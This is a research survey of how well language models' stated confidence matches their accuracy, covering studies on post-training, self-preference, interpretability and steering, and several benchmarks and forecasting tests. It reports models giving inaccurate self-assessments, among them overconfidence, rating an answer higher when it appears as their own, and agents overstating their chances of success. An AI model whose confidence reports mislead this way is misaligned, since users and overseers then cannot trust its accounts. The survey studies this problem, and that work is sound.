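Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, to state its confidence. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3 and people make different mistakes in it, so the model couldn't do well by copying how sure people sound. The training set paired about 10,000 of GPT-3's answers to addition and subtraction problems with its actual accuracy on each type of problem. They then tested the model on questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), against 0.37 for the probability it gave to the words of its answer. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse, at 0.16 against 0.10, so the training carried over only in part.

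When Lin and colleagues replaced labels such as "low" and "high" in that experiment with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", calibration was very slightly better. GPT-3 evidently didn't need the ordinary meaning of the words. It had learned to attach labels to something it already computed about its answers.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Their stated confidence was often better calibrated than agreement among ten replies. For GPT-4 on trivia, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for agreement. For ChatGPT on science exam questions, a single guess with a probability did little better than agreement (0.234 against 0.256), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced ECE to 0.065. For Claude 1 on the science questions, agreement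 was better calibrated than the probability stated with a single guess.

### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model was well calibrated and that post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a chatbot, made its calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) cite this finding in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* and point out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in a chat format and base models without one, so the format might have caused the difference.

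They therefore took six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and tested each as a base model, after post-training without the chat format, and after post-training with the chat format. On MMLU, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. Post-training was therefore the main cause of the higher ECE, at least for answer probabilities.

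*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version with only instruction tuning were both well calibrated when measured by agreement. A third version, which also had preference training, in which a model learns to favour the higher-rated of two replies, was badly miscalibrated. The results differ because pretraining and instruction tuning grade each predicted token with the log score, a proper scoring rule, while preference training only pushes the model towards the higher-rated reply and does not reward honest probabilities.

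RLHF may harm calibration mostly by changing a model's overall level of confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that an early RLHF model looked very poorly calibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities, so at 2.5 a 99%/1% split between two options becomes about 86%/14%. This single adjustment could not have worked if the model's probabilities no longer separated doubtful answers from more reliable ones.

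GPT-4's answer probabilities were also informative. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 gave one group of its answers to US medical licensing questions an average probability of 96%, and 93% of those answers were right. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the answers to which it gave a similar probability.

Later results also show that asking a model for its confidence, as Tian and colleagues advise, doesn't always give the best-calibrated number. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the percentages stated by all six post-trained chat models had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than P(True). Part of the reason may be that the models had to rate all four options, including the three wrong ones, as if each were their own answer.

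### Models rate their own answers higher

A chat format marks each piece of text as the user's or the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this to test whether models favour their own answers. They gave a model a question and an answer, with the answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

The six models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points when confidence was measured by P(True), 18 when the models stated it as a percentage and 27 when they stated it as a phrase. The paper's summary gives the difference as up to 26%. It varied widely between models, and for percentages it was about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, was 8 to 22 points more confident when the answer appeared as its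 own, depending on the method.

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a tendency called sycophancy, which would have pushed the results the other way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model takes the fact that it gave an answer as a sign that the answer is right. The wording could also explain part of the effect, since the request for a percentage used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

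This suggests that calibration can be improved without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is. Doing so lowered ECE on MMLU by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. An ordinary user can do much the same by pasting the question and answer into a new conversation and asking how likely the answer is to be right. The models were still overconfident. Their confidence in a question's four options should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 135% to 243% even when the answers appeared as the user's.

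### Following the number through the model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes several thousand numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Researchers can read an open model's activations, change them, and see how this affects the reply.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model forms its confidence while answering and reports it later, or forms it only when asked, by looking back over the question and answer. The experiments used Gemma 3 27B, mostly on trivia. Each prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. Gemma processes each token using only the text up to that point, so at the line break it has no information that a request is coming.

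Even so, the line break turned out to hold the confidence:

- Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to the activations there raised or lowered the rating that the model later gave. Doing the same one token further on had no effect.
- Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same.
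- Stopping the model from looking back at the question and answer when it wrote the rating changed the rating no more than a control did, about 10% of the time. Stopping it from looking back at the line break changed it about 21% of the time.

The effects also appeared in the expected order, in earlier layers at the line break and in later layers where the model wrote its rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model automatically evaluates its answer just after giving it and stores the result. The evaluation is more than a summary of the words' probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the line-break activations explained 38%. However, the ratings were worse than the average word probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

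A model's activations can hold more information about its errors than its stated confidence does. Cacioli found an extreme case in Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia answers. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. A *probe*, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict something, separated them with an AUROC of up to 0.84.

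Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared how models represent their chance of solving a problem with how they represent the confidence they state. They used three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they asked a model only to solve problems, and fitted a probe to predict how often it would solve each one in 50 attempts. In another, they asked it only how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and fitted a probe to predict the number it stated. Both probes worked. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

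Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a near-right angle between the model's signal of likely accuracy and its stated confidence means the two are about as unrelated as chance would make them. A broader comparison, using ten directions for each, gave average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets.

The answer depended on the measure and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar instead defined the two directions by contrasting high and low cases, the directions were weakly aligned if the model only rated itself (a cosine of up to 0.26), but opposed if one prompt asked it both to rate itself and to solve the problem (as low as −0.63). They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave the number.

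To test whether the confidence direction controls the stated number, they *steered* the model, adding a multiple of that direction to its activations as it replied. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on maths problems was 45% without steering. It rose to 86% with the strongest push upwards and fell to 18% with the strongest push downwards. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer on each question, so that the stated number would match the probe's prediction. ECE on the maths problems fell sharply:

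| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These figures come from averaging 50 steered replies to each question, and that average is easier to correct than the single reply a user reads. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so only developers and people who run open models could use it.

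Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had given with high confidence, replaced each with the right answer, and compared the activations. They focused on cases where this replacement sharply lowered stated confidence. Removing about 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between the models' components eliminated 74% to 79% of this effect.

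Steering those components cut ECE for Llama-3.2-3B on one trivia set from 0.57 to 0.02, but its Brier score fell only to 0.161. An advisor that was right 20% of the time and stated 20% confidence in every answer would get about the same Brier score. So steering may have worked largely by lowering the model's stated confidence in every answer, without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

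### Habits in the numbers

Models also tend to favour certain numbers when they state their confidence. Wang and colleagues, whose reward training left Qwen3-8B stating one of a few high figures, call the distribution of confidence figures a model gives before such training its *confidence prior*. They sampled ten replies to each of a set of maths problems from Qwen3-8B and two other small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the figures clustered at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

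The habit can survive training that penalises it. After its reward training, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues trace this to the way that reinforcement learning works. It can only reward a figure that the model actually tries, and the strength of the push towards a figure is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

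where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states the figure, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward over all the figures it states. Suppose the true chance of being right is 30%, the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, and the model states only 95% or 30%. If it states 30% half the time, the push towards 30% is about 0.11. If it states 30% once in a hundred replies, the push is about 0.004, some 25 times weaker.

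Lin and colleagues saw a simple version of this in GPT-3, which apparently stated a figure such as 96% only if its training examples had included that exact figure.

### Self-knowledge or imitation?

The stated number may reflect the model's assessment of its own answer, or the model may be imitating how people express certainty. People rarely write "I'm 35% sure" and then give an answer, so a model that had learned from their writing would rarely do so either.

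Pure imitation can't explain the experiments on Gemma 3 27B. Copying activations from one question to another changed the model's confidence rating without changing the text, and the model had formed its confidence before it processed the request for a rating. GPT-3's success with arithmetic and arbitrary labels is also hard to explain as pure imitation.

But a model's stated confidence may depend more on whether it would stand by its answer than on whether the answer is true. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". Across four models, including GPT-4o, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was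 0.13 for ratings given as phrases and 0.20 for ratings given as numbers, but only 0.02 for the probabilities of the answer options. The ratings of four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, showed the same pattern.

A model that passed an answer on whenever its rating was above some level would produce a gap like this even if the rating were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness. It could be called noise or commitment, but either way, much of the variation in the ratings had nothing to do with whether the answers were right.

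The probability a model assigns to its answer and its stated confidence can also change differently during a conversation. In *Not One Belief* (2026), an additional turn raised the probability of Qwen2.5-7B's answer without raising its stated confidence on 172 of 200 trivia questions in one set. Phi-4's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. This would not happen if both figures reflected a single stable belief.

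The evidence best supports a mixture of sources. Which answers get higher numbers depends partly on a real evaluation of the answer, although a weaker one than the model's activations would allow. How high the numbers are depends mostly on habit, the form of the request, and whose answer it appears to be. The man with the cold would therefore learn more from the difference between a "90%" and a "60%" from the same chatbot than from either figure alone. However, most of the evidence from inside models comes from open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters. Outside researchers can usually study only the replies of the leading commercial models.

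## How closely does stated confidence match accuracy in current models?

On short questions with known answers, most models tested since 2024 state more confidence than their accuracy warrants. The size of this gap depends at least as much on the questions as on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score among 15 models on one test, where it was underconfident on every type of question, but its calibration error on another test was 46 points.

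### Eleven models and six kinds of question

Michael and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Southern California, preregistered their study. They committed themselves to a plan of analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterwards. Five of their eleven models are reasoning models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. They class the other six, which include GPT-4o and two Llama models, as chat models. Their overall figures, 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, combine question sets with very different results. These are the averages for the eleven models on each set:

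| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | Science trivia with four options | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Judging an answer that the testers supply | 52% | 69% |

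The same models would have appeared underconfident if tested on only the first two sets. The 9-point gap also depends on how the sets are weighted. If each set counts equally, confidence is 80% and accuracy is 73%, a gap of 7 points.

The averages hide large differences between models. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got at least 95% right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45% right and stated between 64% and 90% confidence. Only 86 puzzles remained after data cleaning, though, so a few more right or wrong answers would change these figures.

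In HaluEval, the prompt presents an answer as the model's own earlier answer and asks how likely it is to be right. About half the answers are false. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in the answers was 96%, compared with 60% for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, and 54% for o3. The prompt's wording may have raised some of these figures, since models tend to rate an answer higher when it is presented as their own.

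OpenAI's o3 was mostly underconfident. It answered 98% of both the science and the reading questions correctly, but its average confidence was 83% on science and 76% on reading. Underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, but it leads users to check answers that don't need checking.

### LifeEval, a test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues also wanted questions whose true probability they could calculate directly instead of estimating it from many answers. For these they used the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age.

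A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If the guess is $k$, the margin is $r$ years, the person has reached age $a$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, the true probability is

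$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

The product is the chance of surviving from $a$ to $i$. Suppose a woman has reached 90, and her chances of dying at 90, 91 and 92, if she reaches each age, are 15%, 17% and 18% (made-up figures). A model guesses that she will die at 91, give or take a year. She dies at 90 with probability 0.15, at 91 with probability 0.85 × 0.17 = 0.14, and at 92 with probability 0.85 × 0.83 × 0.18 = 0.13. The guess has a 42% chance of being right, so this one question is enough to establish that a model stating 60% is 18 points overconfident.

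Ten of the eleven models were right 53% to 55% of the time on this test, close to the 56.8% average that the best possible guesses would achieve. Their average confidence varied much more, from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

When models had to be right to within one year, the hardest version, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. The average was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996, so it gave nearly the same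 confidence whether the margin was one year or 20.

Reasoning models may have done better partly because they remembered the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every model's written reasoning for signs of recall. It found strong evidence in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and half of o3's, but in less than 1% of those from the two Claude reasoning models. Among answers with no such evidence, ECE still averaged 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 had only 35 to 45 of these answers each. I most trust the comparison between Claude Sonnet 3.7, with 692 such answers and an ECE of 0.037, and GPT-4o, with 706 and 0.084. Sonnet 3.7 was better calibrated, though by a smaller margin than the one between the group averages.

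### The hard-easy effect

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on hard questions and sometimes underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is statistical rather than a flaw in judgment. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

A perfectly calibrated advisor can show the effect. Suppose half of its questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The advisor classifies three questions in four correctly. Three quarters of the questions it classifies as easy are easy, so its accuracy on that group is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, and it states 80%. Its accuracy on the questions it classifies as hard is 60%, and it states 60%, so its ECE is 0.

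A tester then sorts the questions by their real difficulty. On the easy ones, the advisor's average confidence is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, against 90% accuracy, so it appears underconfident by 15 points. On the hard ones, its average confidence is 65%, against 50% accuracy, so it appears overconfident by 15 points. Both gaps arise because the tester sorted the questions by something the advisor couldn't fully see, not because anything is wrong with the advisor.

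A test made of hard questions can make a calibrated advisor look overconfident. If the advisor answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and a tester keeps only the 100 it got wrong, it will look 90 points overconfident on those.

In the example, the errors that noise causes on easy and hard questions cancel out. The same is roughly true of the reasoning models on LifeEval, whose stated confidence averaged 53.5% and accuracy 54.2%, so noise could account for most of their hard-easy effect. The chat models' stated confidence averaged 66.5% and their accuracy 52.8%. Noise could produce that gap only if the models expected easier questions, but each LifeEval question specifies whether they have one year of leeway or 20.

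In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on new yes-or-no reasoning problems generated by a program, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. All five were overconfident, by amounts ranging from 20 points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. When GPT-4o's or o1's stated confidence was 10 points lower, its accuracy was about 25 points lower. Random error alone would not explain this, because some of the low confidence figures would be low by accident, and accuracy would then change by less than confidence.

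Among people answering the same problems, accuracy fell about 5 points for each 10-point fall in confidence. People were also much better calibrated overall than the two models, at 66% right and 70% confident, although the answers they called certain were right only 81% of the time. The models' stated confidence stayed within a narrow range near the top of the scale, so a "90%" from them was a stronger warning of error than it looked.

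### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on their 200 private questions. Fifty questions describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom, and ask where something ends up. Fifty are calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong option, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The last fifty ask for facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered everything three times.

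ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the scores with that of an advisor who guesses at random among the four options and states 25% each time. Its expected Brier score is 0.1875, the same penalty that they give a refusal. The best models scored 0.103. Five of the 15 did worse than the guesser, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

That baseline is a bit unfair because low accuracy makes a Brier score look better than it should. I find it more informative to compare each model with an advisor of the same accuracy who gives that accuracy as their confidence in every answer.

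| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
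| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 gives useful confidence figures, even though it was one of the five models that scored worse than the guesser. The figures from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are no more useful than a fixed number, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would score far better if it gave the same number every time. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's figures were either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy was about the same in both groups.

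The human's confidence figures were the most informative and had the lowest ECE. But they came from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly a minute per question, so they are very weak evidence about people in general. They do suggest that the models' scores, though good, could be improved.

Models were also underconfident on questions whose answers they couldn't know. They mostly stated 25% confidence but guessed right far more often than that. Perhaps the wrong options were less plausible than their author intended. If so, the models used this clue when guessing but didn't account for it in their stated confidence.

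### Humanity's Last Exam

The calibration figures that cover the most models come from a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, run by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published its questions, which came from nearly 1,000 subject experts, and found that the leading models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration. On the Scale Labs leaderboard for the test, each model answers 2,500 questions and states its confidence, and another model marks the answers. The calibration error is the root mean square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is never smaller than the average overconfidence.

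When *Humanity's Last Exam* launched in early 2025, models got less than 10% of its questions right, with calibration errors above 80 points. On Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam in August 2025, the most accurate model got 25.3% right with an error of 50. After an update in September 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% right with an error of 39. The lowest error among the leading models was 20, for a model that got 46.5% right. The next most accurate model got 46.4% right but had an error of 51.

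Those last two models are equally accurate, but their figures mean different things to a user. The first model's average confidence was at most 67%, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error. The second model's calibration error is about what it would be if the model stated 97% on every question. Much of the improvement since 2025 probably comes from higher accuracy, because a model that always states 95% halves its calibration error by going from 5% right to 50% right.

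Two features of the test inflate these errors. First, the organizers accepted a question for human review only if several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance). This selection makes a calibrated advisor look overconfident. It applies most directly to the models of 2024 and less to later ones, which weren't used to choose the original questions. Second, some answers in the key may be wrong. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article on the test, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's own team partly replicated this. If 30% of a key is wrong, a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence is marked correct on only about 42% of questions, so it appears 18 points overconfident.

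Even so, the errors are too large for these two features to explain easily. The same article lists results from February 2026 for models that are close relatives of those in ConfidenceBench, or the very same ones:

| Model on Humanity's Last Exam | Accuracy | Calibration error | Result in ConfidenceBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points | ECE of 6.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points | ECE of 8.6 points |
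| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | ECE of 6.7 points (GPT-5 Standard) |

The two error measures differ, and most of the exam's questions aren't multiple choice, but a gap this large means that a model doesn't have a single level of calibration that a user could look up. Opus 4.6 is underconfident on questions about marbles and mugs and far too confident on graduate-level chemistry. Relying on its stated 90% is therefore riskier for a hard question than for an easy one.

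### Declining to answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. The company designed it to avoid rewarding guesses (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A test that gives points for right answers but doesn't penalise wrong ones encourages developers to train models to attempt every question.

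The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer scores zero. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above one half. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score implies that it got about 22% of questions wrong. Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it did not get right. Combined with its score, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions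 right and 5% wrong, and declined or was only partly right on the remaining 36%. Per hundred questions, Fable gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones.

For the man asking about his decongestant, Carbon looks like the safer advisor. But the test doesn't require models to state a probability, so its scores don't show how far he can trust one. An answer counts the same whether the model would have called it 55% or 99% likely to be right. Fable might have stated low confidence on most of its wrong answers, which would have been nearly as useful to him as declining to answer, but its score would still be 46. The scoring also rewards a model for answering when it is 51% confident, far below the 99% he wants before he skips the call to the pharmacist.

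### Which patterns hold across the studies

Difficulty has the most consistent effect on overconfidence. Models were more overconfident on harder questions in both sets of reasoning problems and in LifeEval, and more overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam than on ConfidenceBench. Part of this increase is the statistical artefact, but users see the same overconfidence on hard questions whatever its cause.

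The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In LifeEval, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models, and reasoning models gave fewer round numbers. ConfidenceBench allows a cleaner comparison because it tested the same model, GPT-5, at three reasoning settings. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, while results at a single setting varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs. So some reasoning probably helps, but more doesn't clearly help further.

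Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, goes against the pattern. It stated 99% confidence on the true-or-false trivia and got 85% right. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) found similar overconfidence on 6,000 other questions. With extended reasoning switched on, the model stated 99.5% confidence and got 80.9% right.

I would not put much weight on the rest of that study. It reports that Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 answered 7% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the marking probably failed. It also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence scores had an average of 86 and a standard deviation of 41, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 100.

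Ghosh and Panday also conclude that less capable models are more overconfident, which they compare to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves. But three of their four models stated an average confidence of 96% or more, regardless of accuracy. Overconfidence is stated confidence minus accuracy, so when confidence stays near the top, a less accurate model is necessarily more overconfident.

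Larger models look better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, but mostly because they are more accurate. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model had the better Brier score in each family. Their ECE figures often rank the same pairs the other way:

| Larger and smaller model | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.103 and 0.145 | 0.069 and 0.096 |
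| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.149 and 0.183 | 0.141 and 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 0.213 and 0.227 | 0.198 and 0.188 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Nano | 0.131 and 0.133 | 0.091 and 0.083 |

Newer models aren't reliably better. Each version of Claude Opus from 4.1 to 4.6 had a better Brier score than the one before, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in ConfidenceBench, was the worst of the 15. Claude Sonnet 4 was much worse than Sonnet 3.7 at judging supplied answers.

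### The newest models

The strongest public models at the end of 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are newer than every model in the two studies that provide most of this evidence. Most public results for closely related models measure accuracy or abstention. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* list a score of 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on a 1,000-question revision of Humanity's Last Exam, but no calibration error. Developers' system cards have been little help, since the reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed did not cover calibration.

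*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a prompt. If the hard-easy effect holds for these models, they would be somewhat underconfident on such questions overall. A user would care more about whether a model's confidence drops on the few questions it gets wrong, which these scores can't show because they count only right answers.

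## Does calibration on test questions carry over to forecasts, long tasks and professional advice?

Nearly all the results so far come from short questions that already had one right answer, but much of the advice people want is different. The man with the cold might ask whether he will be well enough to fly on Friday, which nobody knows yet. He might get a reply that makes ten separate claims. He might give the problem to an *agent*, a model that works through many steps on its own, such as searching the web or running programs, before answering. He might forget to mention a second medicine, or tell the chatbot that it is wrong.

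Stated confidence is much more reliable in some of these cases than in others. The best forecasting systems now score about as well as skilled people, but in one study, agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average that they would succeed, and they succeeded less than a third of the time.

### Forecasts

Forecasts make good tests because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happens after its training data ends. Testers record the model's probabilities, wait for the outcomes, and calculate a Brier score. A low score means little by itself, so they compare it with the score for always stating the *base rate*, the share of questions that turn out "yes".

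Models without web access barely beat that standard. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 on, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for the base rate. Even this small lead may overstate their forecasting ability, because three of the four had training data that ran past June 2025 and may have included some of the outcomes. Opus 4.1, whose data probably ended in March 2025, is the least likely to have been trained on the outcomes, and it scored best.

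*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from Kalshi, another betting site. All five were overconfident in their yes-or-no answers, Claude Opus 4.5 by about 5 points and the others by 9 to 16. When their confidence was above 90%, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

Nel also reports that GPT-5.2 was by far the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.395, but this is probably an artefact of how the model answered the prompt. It was asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once in 300 questions, although only 40% of the events happened and it was right 65% of the time. It seems to have stated its confidence in its answer, whether yes or no. On that reading, it was 80% confident and 65% right, much like the other models.

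Systems built for forecasting, which search the news and combine several forecasts, do much better. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, compares them with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. About half of its questions come from betting and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from databases of figures such as share prices.

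The superforecasters and the newest systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For questions from betting and forecasting sites, the difficulty is the squared error of the site's own probability on the day the forecast was due, according to *The copier line*, a forum post that examines the benchmark's code. A forecaster with a squared error of 0.10 on a question where the site's was 0.16 therefore ranks above one with 0.05 on a question where the site's was 0.04. The leaderboard uses a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI.

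In late 2025, superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that the models would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

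*Not So Fast*, published by the superforecasters' company, Good Judgment, objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute lists the same caveat. The human result on market questions also rests on only 57 resolved questions, according to *The copier line*.

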